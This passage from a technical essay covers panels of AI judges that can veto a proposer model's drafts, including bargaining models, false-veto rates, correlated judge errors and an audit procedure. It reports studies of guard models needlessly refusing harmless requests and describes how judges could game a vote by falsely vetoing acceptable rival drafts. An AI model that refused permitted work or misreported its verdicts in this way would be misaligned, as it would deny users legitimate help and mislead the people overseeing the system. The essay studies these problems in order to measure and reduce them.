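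In the third case, the player who moved first could have included a compromise, the option that both players ranked second, but often listed only their own favourite and two options that both disliked. Some partners reacted to this greedy list by picking one of the bad options, which cost both players money. Partners rarely did this in the second case, where there was no compromise to leave out. Many first movers may have expected this reaction, since 42% of them included the compromise.

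AI judges might not retaliate like this. In Ali's games, the language models voted strictly according to their groups' payoffs. That makes bad outcomes less likely but removes one reason for a proposer to be fair. The experiments had only two sides, who knew each other's preferences. With three judges, the designer could ask for a shortlist of four and let each judge strike one option.

### Menus for a judge whose limits are unknown

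A proposer may also choose to offer several responses if it doesn't know what the judge will accept. Suppose responses about fasting range from a refusal, at 0, to full detail, at 1.0, and the proposer wants full detail. The only judge's ideal is 0.7 with 80% probability and 0.4 otherwise.

| What the proposer offers | Result if the judge's ideal is 0.4 | If it is 0.7 | Average level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
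| 0.8 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 only | Refusal | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| A choice of 0.4 or 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

The menu is best for the proposer, and it gives the stricter judge what it wants. The more permissive judge's ideal is equally far from 0.4 and 1.0, and the table is based on the assumption that this judge picks the one the proposer prefers. The more permissive judge would have preferred the single offer of 0.8.

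Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, work out the best menu for the proposer when the judge's ideal could be anywhere in a continuous range. They find that the proposer often does best to offer everything between the default and its own ideal. This is optimal if ideals closer to the proposer's are never more likely than ideals farther away, or if the proposer is risk-averse enough.

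Suppose the proposer removes the responses between 0.4 and 0.6 from the menu. A judge with an ideal of 0.45 then picks 0.4, which is worse for the proposer, and a judge with an ideal of 0.55 picks 0.6, which is better. If the lower ideal is at least as likely as the higher one, the proposer gains nothing on average by removing those responses, and it takes on more risk.

The benefit of offering a full menu can be substantial. Suppose the judge's ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the proposer's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 1.0. The proposer's best single offer is then two thirds, which the judge vetoes a third of the time, and the proposer's average loss is 0.41. With the full menu, the judge always gets its ideal and has no need to veto, and the proposer's average loss falls to 0.33.

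The proposer can offer less choice to a judge it expects to agree with it than to one it expects to be difficult. If the judge's ideal is more likely to be close to the proposer's own than far from it, the proposer may set a minimum and offer only options above it. In some cases it offers only its own favourite.

A designer could hide the judge's exact instructions from the proposer, which would give the proposer a reason to offer a menu of responses. A proposer that knew the judge's limit would instead offer a single response that the judge would barely accept. But the model has only one judge. With several judges, secrecy makes it harder to find a response they all accept, and if every judge has a veto, one judge's choice from the menu may be unacceptable to another.

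### Making offers one after another

A proposer could instead make one offer at a time and learn from each rejection. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) models a proposer who can keep making offers until the judge accepts one. As with two rounds, the judge may pretend to be strict, and a judge that expects the proposer to compromise quickly can get an outcome close to its ideal.

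But the proposer can sometimes do as well as it would with the best menu by making its most cautious offer first. In the example above, it would start just below 0.4. The stricter judge accepts, and the more permissive one rejects because it expects 1.0 next and slightly prefers that. After a rejection, the proposer knows it faces the more permissive judge and has no reason to offer less than 1.0.

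Both patterns can be equilibria, so the result depends on what each side expects of the other. A proposer that can repeat its offers sometimes does worse than one that can make only one offer. Unlimited revision rounds therefore don't reliably favour either side, and two language models trained on different bargaining habits might behave differently under the same rules.

### Drafting from everyone's stated views

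So far, each proposer has written for itself. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in the journal *Science* in 2024, drafts from the opinions of a whole group. It works like this:

1. Each member of the group writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model trained for the task reads the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and a vote based on these predicted rankings picks one.
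4. The machine repeats the last two steps until it has four candidates.
5. The members rank the four themselves, and a second vote picks the winner.
6. The members criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to write revised versions.

Tessler and colleagues tried the machine in a citizens' assembly. According to Chooi and colleagues, groups that used it moved towards a common position and became less polarised. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the majority's opinions had dominated the winning statements, by converting the opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and estimating how much each opinion had contributed. Minority opinions had a noticeable influence on average, but this doesn't guarantee that the minority in any particular group will have any.

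The members contribute to every draft, but the machine writes 64 before the first vote and shows them only four. It eliminates the rest by predicting how the members would rank them. If the predictions are wrong about a minority, the machine can discard the draft that this minority would have liked best, and nobody in the group will know. The members also have no veto, and Chooi and colleagues object that both votes let a slight majority override everyone else. They suggest replacing the votes with a procedure that always picks from the proportional veto core.

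Their own simulations suggest that a drafting model needs to know more than what people say. On five of six topics, a model that had read 20 of the voters' statements wrote common-ground statements that were slightly easier to block than those of a model that had seen only the topic. A model that also saw how the voters ranked those 20 statements did better than both on all six topics.

In the test with only conservative voters on abortion, reading the statements lowered the average critical ε only from 0.28 to 0.23, and seeing the rankings as well lowered it to 0.20. A model that sees everyone's opinions may still write what it would have written without them. A designer can test for this by changing the opinions and checking whether the draft changes.

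The online deliberation platforms Polis and Remesh let participants write the statements themselves. Both identify statements with high approval in every cluster of users. This spreads the power to propose more widely, but a good compromise can pass only if somebody thinks of it.

### Returning several statements

Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues developed, produces a short list of statements that represents the population, instead of one statement that has to suit everyone, so a minority can have a statement of its own. Suppose 100 people are to get five statements. A model looks for a statement that some group of 20 likes as much as possible. The procedure adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80.

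This is hard for the model, which has to identify a group and find the statement that does best for it. It may miss a good statement. Chooi and colleagues' veto procedure only requires the model to produce varied drafts.

The list, like several labelled answers, doesn't help when one group objects to anyone reading what another group wants. A designer who needs one response could use the statements as a shortlist and let the judges strike some of them. This would stop the proposer from filling the shortlist with copies of its favourite, and each large enough group that agrees on something would have a candidate.

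### Putting counter-proposals to a vote

A designer can also keep a single proposer but require a vote on any judge's counter-proposal. This rule would have dealt with the main failure in Ali's games, which was that compromises requested by another representative usually never reached a vote.

If the counter-proposal replaces the first draft, the power to propose moves to whoever goes last. In the fasting case, if the 1.0 group proposes 0.6, the 0.3 group's judge can veto that and propose 0.3 instead. The other groups will accept because the only alternative is a refusal.

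de Clippel and colleagues describe a procedure by Nejat Anbarci that makes rejection costly. Two parties take turns proposing from a fixed list. If one rejects a name, that name is out for good, and the party that rejected it proposes next. If only one name remains, it wins. With five responses and opposite rankings, both parties do best to settle on the middle one, as with a shortlist of three.

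With more than two judges, keeping every draft as a candidate is simpler. Each judge may submit one alternative, whether or not it objects to the original. The system discards any draft that at least one judge considers worse than the default, then holds a majority vote on the rest. In the fasting case, this leaves the drafts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The draft at 0.5 beats the one at 0.3 by three votes to one and ties with the one at 0.6. The user therefore gets 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the tie-break, whoever writes the first draft.

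Judges can game this rule by vetoing acceptable rivals to their own drafts. If the 0.3 group's judge falsely reports that 0.5 and 0.6 are worse than a refusal, only 0.3 survives. If every judge does the same, no draft survives. With AI judges, unlike a committee of people, the designer can guard against this by showing each draft to a fresh copy of the judge that knows nothing about the other drafts. The copy is asked only whether its group would prefer that draft to the default. This works only if the copies answer honestly instead of guessing at the rest of the procedure.

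The rule also costs more to run. With three judges, it can require four drafts, 12 verdicts and a final vote, instead of one draft and three verdicts. A designer could save money by inviting counter-proposals only after a veto, but that would reward judges for vetoing drafts they could accept. Inviting counter-proposals on a random sample of requests would avoid this. The designer could also learn from the winning counter-proposals which compromises the usual proposer keeps missing.

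## Testing the judges and the finished system for bias

Every design so far relies on judges that vote as their value groups would. A *false veto* occurs when a judge blocks a response that its group would have accepted. This leaves the group worse off, along with everyone else who preferred that response to the default.

To count false vetoes, a designer has to ask members of the group whether they prefer each draft to the default, and compare their answers with the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include drafts the judge accepted. Suppose a group would accept 900 of 1,000 drafts, and its judge blocks 5% of those and 80% of the other 100. The judge then casts 125 vetoes, of which 45 are false. An auditor who looked only at rejected drafts would find that 36% of the vetoes were wrong, but would miss the 20 bad drafts the judge let through.

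### How false vetoes add up

One rejection is enough to stop a response, so a panel blocks more acceptable responses than any of its members would alone. If each of *k* judges wrongly vetoes a share *p* of the responses that every group would accept, and the judges' mistakes are independent, the panel blocks a share 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of those responses.

| Number of judges | Blocked if each judge errs 5% of the time | Blocked if each errs 10% of the time |
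|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 9 | 37% | 61% |

If the judges all make the same mistakes, the panel blocks only 5% or 10%, however many judges it has.

A revision round can repair some of this damage. If five independent judges each wrongly block 5% of acceptable drafts, and their errors on the second draft are independent of their errors on the first, two acceptable drafts in a row will both be blocked only about 5% of the time. But a judge that reacts to the topic will probably block the second draft too.

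### How often guard models block harmless answers

Research on needless refusals by guard models gives some idea of how common false vetoes can be. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but harmless requests from four datasets. GPT-5 classified which refusals were needless.

| Guard model | OrBench-Hard-1K | FalseReject | MorBench | OverBench | Average |
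|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Stream-0.6B | 49.9% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| Nemotron-4B | 53.0% | 21.4% | 1.9% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 10.2% | 27.4% | 2.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-Stream-8B | 22.7% | 10.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream | 11.6% | 9.1% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 7.2% |

Nemotron-4B's false-veto rate ranges from 1.9% to 53% across these datasets, so a false-veto rate means little unless we know which requests it was measured on. The datasets deliberately collect borderline requests, so the rates on ordinary requests are probably much lower.

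Guards did better when they read the answer as well as the request. This cut the average from 26% to 17% for one small Qwen guard and from 17% to 11% for YuFeng-XGuard.

A guard that checks each word as GPT-4o writes may stop at "overdose" even if the answer is about preventing overdoses. To avoid this, FreoStream, the researchers' own guard, runs a second check when its first raises an alarm. The second check predicts how the answer will continue, and the system blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. Adding the second check lowered the average rate of needless refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of attacks designed to get around the guard rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Even so, five independent judges, each with a false-veto rate of 7.2%, would together block 31% of acceptable responses.

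*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) reports much higher rates for guards on models that take both images and text. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, existing guards refused between 71% and 100%, and the researchers' own guard refused 58% or 63%, depending on the model. One existing guard blocked everything in every test, so the highest figures may reflect how the researchers set up the guards more than what the guards can do. Li and Zhan attribute the problem to guards that judge the request instead of the response. A model often answers a dangerous request with a warning or refusal, which there is no reason to block.

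All these guards enforce a general safety policy. A judge that represents a value group could have a higher or lower false-veto rate, and only members of that group can show which.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The table of false vetoes shows the two extremes, in which judges' mistakes are either independent or identical. To find out where real panels fall between them, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

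Kohli measured the correlation between each two judges' errors, which averaged 0.39, and converted it into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

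Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The effective number of votes stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across three more datasets and several prompts, though the models tested are older than today's best.

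Kohli studied majority votes. In a veto panel, one mistaken judge is enough to cause a false veto, while a harmful response gets through only if every judge misses it. At least one of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on 71% of the sentence pairs, compared with about 97% if they had the same error rates but erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If veto-holding judges err in the same pattern, their shared errors would prevent only some of the false vetoes but remove most of the extra protection that a large panel seems to offer.

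A designer also can't put 2.2 into the false-veto formula in place of the number of judges, because the result depends on how the judges' mistakes cluster as well as on their average correlation. If each judge has a false-veto rate of 5%, the formula would give 11%. But if the nine judges all give the same verdict on 39% of responses and err independently on the rest, the correlation is 0.39 and they block 25% of acceptable responses. If some responses are more likely than others to trigger every judge, the panel can block about 16% at the same correlation. It is safer to run the whole panel on responses that every group accepts and count how many it blocks.

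Kohli's judges all answered the same question, so any shared error was a fault, but judges for different value groups may agree because their groups do. A designer should therefore compare the correlation between two judges' verdicts with the correlation between their groups' own ratings. If the judges agree much more often than the groups do, at least one judge is failing to represent its group.

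### Judges that pick a side

Some judges, such as the equality judge that rejected a one-sided draft in the Senegal case, have to decide whether an answer treats two sides fairly. This requires recognising when evidence points both ways, a skill that Xu (2026) tested in *Cherry-pick Override*. Language models read a claim and the evidence about it, then labelled the claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models labelled the claim as refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

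This panel, deciding by majority vote, picked a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%). Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21% to 48%. The instructions told the models not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. When Xu replaced these instructions with neutral ones that only listed the labels, the four newer models picked a side on 59% to 64%. The claims and labels come from an existing dataset, and Xu did not complete a planned human check of the labels.

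Xu then tried adding a veto. A separate model, the validator, broke each claim into parts. If it found mixed evidence on any part, it changed a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "conflicting". Letting any one of the three judges do the same worked about equally well.

| Rule | Picked a side when evidence conflicted | Correct when evidence was one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three judges | 18.7% | 78% |
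| Majority, with a validator veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Any judge can insist on "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |

The validator prevented 13 errors on the 150 conflicting claims but lost 13 correct verdicts on the 100 one-sided ones. These counts match partly because Xu deliberately included many conflicting claims. In the part of the dataset where Xu lists the total for every label, about 8% of claims are conflicting and 85% are one-sided. If the same rates held for 1,000 claims in those proportions, the veto would prevent about seven errors and lose about 111 correct verdicts.

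The judges' confidence was little help in finding the errors. It averaged 0.90 when the panel wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when the panel was right to pick one. Xu got better results by asking the models in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both quoted passages from each side. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Two other models failed the validity check for this test. A designer could therefore ask a judge about each side separately and use an ordinary program to determine the final verdict, as with lists of criteria.

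The same model can also be neutral in one role and take sides in another. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were most often neutral when they answered the questions themselves. When they judged two arguments, all of them declared far fewer ties, even though the instructions allowed them. In debates between two models, the share of ties depended mostly on which model judged and hardly at all on which models debated. These models are now old, but the finding matters for any test that swaps roles, because a model may behave differently as a judge than as a proposer even when it represents the same group.

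### Whether the roles carry different values

A panel can have three judges with three sets of instructions and still apply only one set of values, those of the underlying model. Wu and Bodhwani give a test for this. It compares the model's answers with and without a group's instructions, and measures how far each set of answers is from those of the group itself:

improvement = distance without instructions − distance with instructions

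Suppose a group's members accept 40% of drafts, while a model accepts 70% without group instructions and 15% when told to speak for the group. The instructions moved the model by 55 percentage points but overshot, leaving it only five points closer to the group. The judge now exaggerates the group's strictness and will veto many drafts that members would accept. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which the groups hardly differ, since a judge that changes its answers to those questions is probably relying on a stereotype. A designer should also compare individual verdicts, because a judge can match the group's acceptance rate while accepting different drafts.

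Agents given different instructions may not keep those differences when they discuss a question. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about a moral dilemma or news story, along with an initial position of yes or no. After three rounds, the majority position matched the underlying model's own answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. Two yes-or-no answers match by chance at least half the time if both lean the same way, so this is evidence of only a moderate pull towards the model's prior view. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but did little to stop the groups from losing facts. By the end, some groups had dropped about 72% of the facts that mattered most to the question.

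Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a slight bias can take over a group of identical agents. The explanation uses a model from physics in which each agent chooses between two options. Let *m* be the average opinion, from −1 if everyone rejects the favoured option to +1 if everyone chooses it. In the next round it becomes

tanh((*Jm* + *h*)/*T*)

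where *J* is the agents' tendency to conform, *h* is their built-in bias and *T* is the randomness of their choices. Take *J* = 1 and a small bias of *h* = 0.05. With a *T* of 2, the group settles with about 52% choosing the favoured option. With a *T* of 0.5, about 98% do. In a very large group the change is abrupt and happens when *T* equals *J*, while in a small one it is more gradual.

Okawa found the same pattern in language models. Six copies of GPT-3.5 discussed whether an answer by GPT-3.5 or one by GPT-4 was better. When the randomness of the models' output was set low, a slight preference for GPT-3.5's answers became a consensus within one or two rounds. Higher randomness or a mixture of different agents weakened the effect. This is also a reason not to use the same model as both proposer and judge, since the judge may favour the proposer's drafts for reasons unrelated to any group's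 values.

A change in one agent's values can spread in the same way. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) had an agent read five other agents' answers to questions about 56 values, after making some of the five express extreme views. For each one-point rise in the average score of the answers it read, on a ten-point scale, the agent's own score rose by 0.32 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 0.61 points (Gemma-3-27B), averaged over all the values. Qwen3-8B's scores moved little on widely shared values such as true friendship, but a lot on values such as preserving one's public image.

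These differences grow as answers pass from one layer of agents to the next. Among the values that Liu and colleagues followed through a network, the most easily influenced had 98% of a change passed on, and the most resistant had 28%. If every layer passes on changes at these rates, 94% of a change in the first value remains after three layers, but only 2% of a change in the second. They also found that a change had more effect when the altered agent could reach more of the agents that produced the final output.

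When every judge reads the proposer's draft, the proposer has the most opportunity to spread its values. Judges that vote without seeing each other's comments can't influence one another. If the judges confer, the designer should record each judge's verdict before and after the discussion.

### Hidden vetoes

A judge can shape every response without rejecting any. In the fasting example, the proposer never offers more detail than the most cautious judge will accept. This *hidden veto* does not appear in a record of votes.

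Hidden vetoes can arise when the designer either tells the proposer what its judges object to or trains it with a reward for every draft that passes. In training, the proposer at first writes a variety of drafts, and the judges reject some of them. Each rejection makes similar drafts less likely, until the proposer rarely writes anything a judge would reject. The rejection rate falls to almost nothing, even though the judges have more influence than before. If some of the early rejections were false vetoes, the proposer learns to avoid those kinds of drafts too.

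A low rejection rate can therefore mean that a judge is powerful, that it accepts everything, or that the groups agree. To tell these apart, a designer can give the judges drafts from a model that has never been trained or instructed to satisfy them. Suppose a judge rejects 1% of the proposer's drafts and 30% of these independent ones. If the two models otherwise write alike, most of the judge's influence comes from the proposer avoiding drafts the judge would reject, which the 1% rate doesn't show. The group's members can then read the drafts the judge rejected and decide how many rejections were justified.

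Switching the judge off is not enough to reveal a hidden veto, because the proposer may still avoid drafts it expects the judge to reject. If the proposer learned about the judge from its instructions, the designer has to give it new instructions that leave the judge out. If it learned in training, it will keep avoiding those drafts, so the designer has to retrain it without that judge or go back to an earlier version.

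### An audit of the whole system

The following audit combines these tests. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Choose a fixed set of requests, including some on which the groups hardly differ, and run the current system on all of them. Run it a second time with no changes, to see how much the results vary by chance.
2. Let each group propose in turn, with the other groups as judges.
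3. Remove one judge at a time, and adjust the proposer so that it no longer writes for that judge.
4. Change the default, for example from a refusal to a short summary.
5. Remove the group instructions from every role, which shows what the underlying model does by itself.
6. In every run, record all the votes, the changes that judges asked for, and the drafts that the proposer wrote but didn't submit.
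7. Have members of each group rate the final outputs without knowing which run they came from.

The records in step 6 show whether the proposer passed over a good compromise, as it often did in Ali's bargaining games.

This table gives invented results for the three groups in the Senegal case, with the economics group proposing in the current system. The figures are the percentages of outputs that each group's members found acceptable.

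| Run | Economics | Equality | Religious context | What the result points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 80 | 62 | 45 | |
| Same system again | 79 | 63 | 44 | Chance alone moves the figures by about a point |
| Religious-context group proposes | 66 | 61 | 68 | The proposer's role is worth a lot |
| Equality judge removed | 82 | 41 | 46 | This judge protects its group |
| Religious-context judge removed | 80 | 62 | 45 | This judge's veto has no effect |
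| Summary instead of refusal as the default | 82 | 52 | 55 | The old default favoured the equality group |
| No group instructions in any role | 70 | 40 | 31 | The instructions make a real difference |

The audit suggests two reasons why the religious-context group does badly in the current system. The main one is the proposer's role, since the group gains 23 points when it proposes. The group also loses ten points because of the refusal default.

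Its judge needs a closer look, because there are several possible reasons why removing it changed nothing. The judge may accept drafts that its group dislikes, which a comparison of its verdicts with the group's ratings would show. The other judges may already block everything this judge would block, which the votes would show. Or the proposer may still be avoiding drafts that this judge would reject, which the independent drafts would show.

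If the equality group had been happier without its own judge, that judge's vetoes would have been mostly false. If neither swapping the proposer nor removing all the instructions had made a difference, the likely cause would have been a shared model prior. The designer could check this by using a different model in one of the roles, but models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. A better check would be to have people from the group replace the judge for a sample of requests.

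Models can behave differently as proposers and as judges, so the result of the proposer swap also needs checking. The simplest check is to show each judge drafts that a proposer wrote for the same group. The judge should accept nearly all of them. If it rejects many, the proposer and judge are applying different versions of the group's values, and the swap's result reflects that difference as well as the advantage of proposing.

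These runs correspond to the three tests of fairness. Swapping the proposer is the role-swap test. For the default test, each group must also say whether it prefers each output to the default. Comparing each group's gains with its size gives a rough check of proportional influence.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of requests needed depends on the size of the difference the designer wants to detect. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level when about half the outputs are acceptable to the group.

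| Difference in approval | Different requests in each run | Same requests in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 per run | 940 |
| 10 points | 390 per run | 230 |
| 20 points | 97 per run | 56 |

Using the same requests in both runs helps because it keeps differences in difficulty between requests out of the comparison. The last column assumes that the group's verdict changes on 30% of requests, and the saving is larger if fewer change. Several answers to one request don't count as several cases.

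False-veto rates are low, so they need their own sample-size calculation. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 acceptable drafts per judge. If a judge blocks none of 300 acceptable drafts, the designer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1% on drafts of that kind. Kohli found that the effective number of votes, which reflects the correlation between judges, settled after about 200 items.

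An audit also makes many comparisons at once. Five changes and three groups give 15 comparisons. If these were independent and none of the changes had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 15 solves this problem but requires about 80% more requests.

Small groups are harder to measure because the same few people supply most of the ratings. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of people behind each group's figure and the resulting uncertainty. The formula for effective votes also applies here. If ten people each rate 40 outputs, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 ratings count as only 400/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 82 independent ones. Having the same people rate both runs reduces the problem, because a strict rater is then strict about both.
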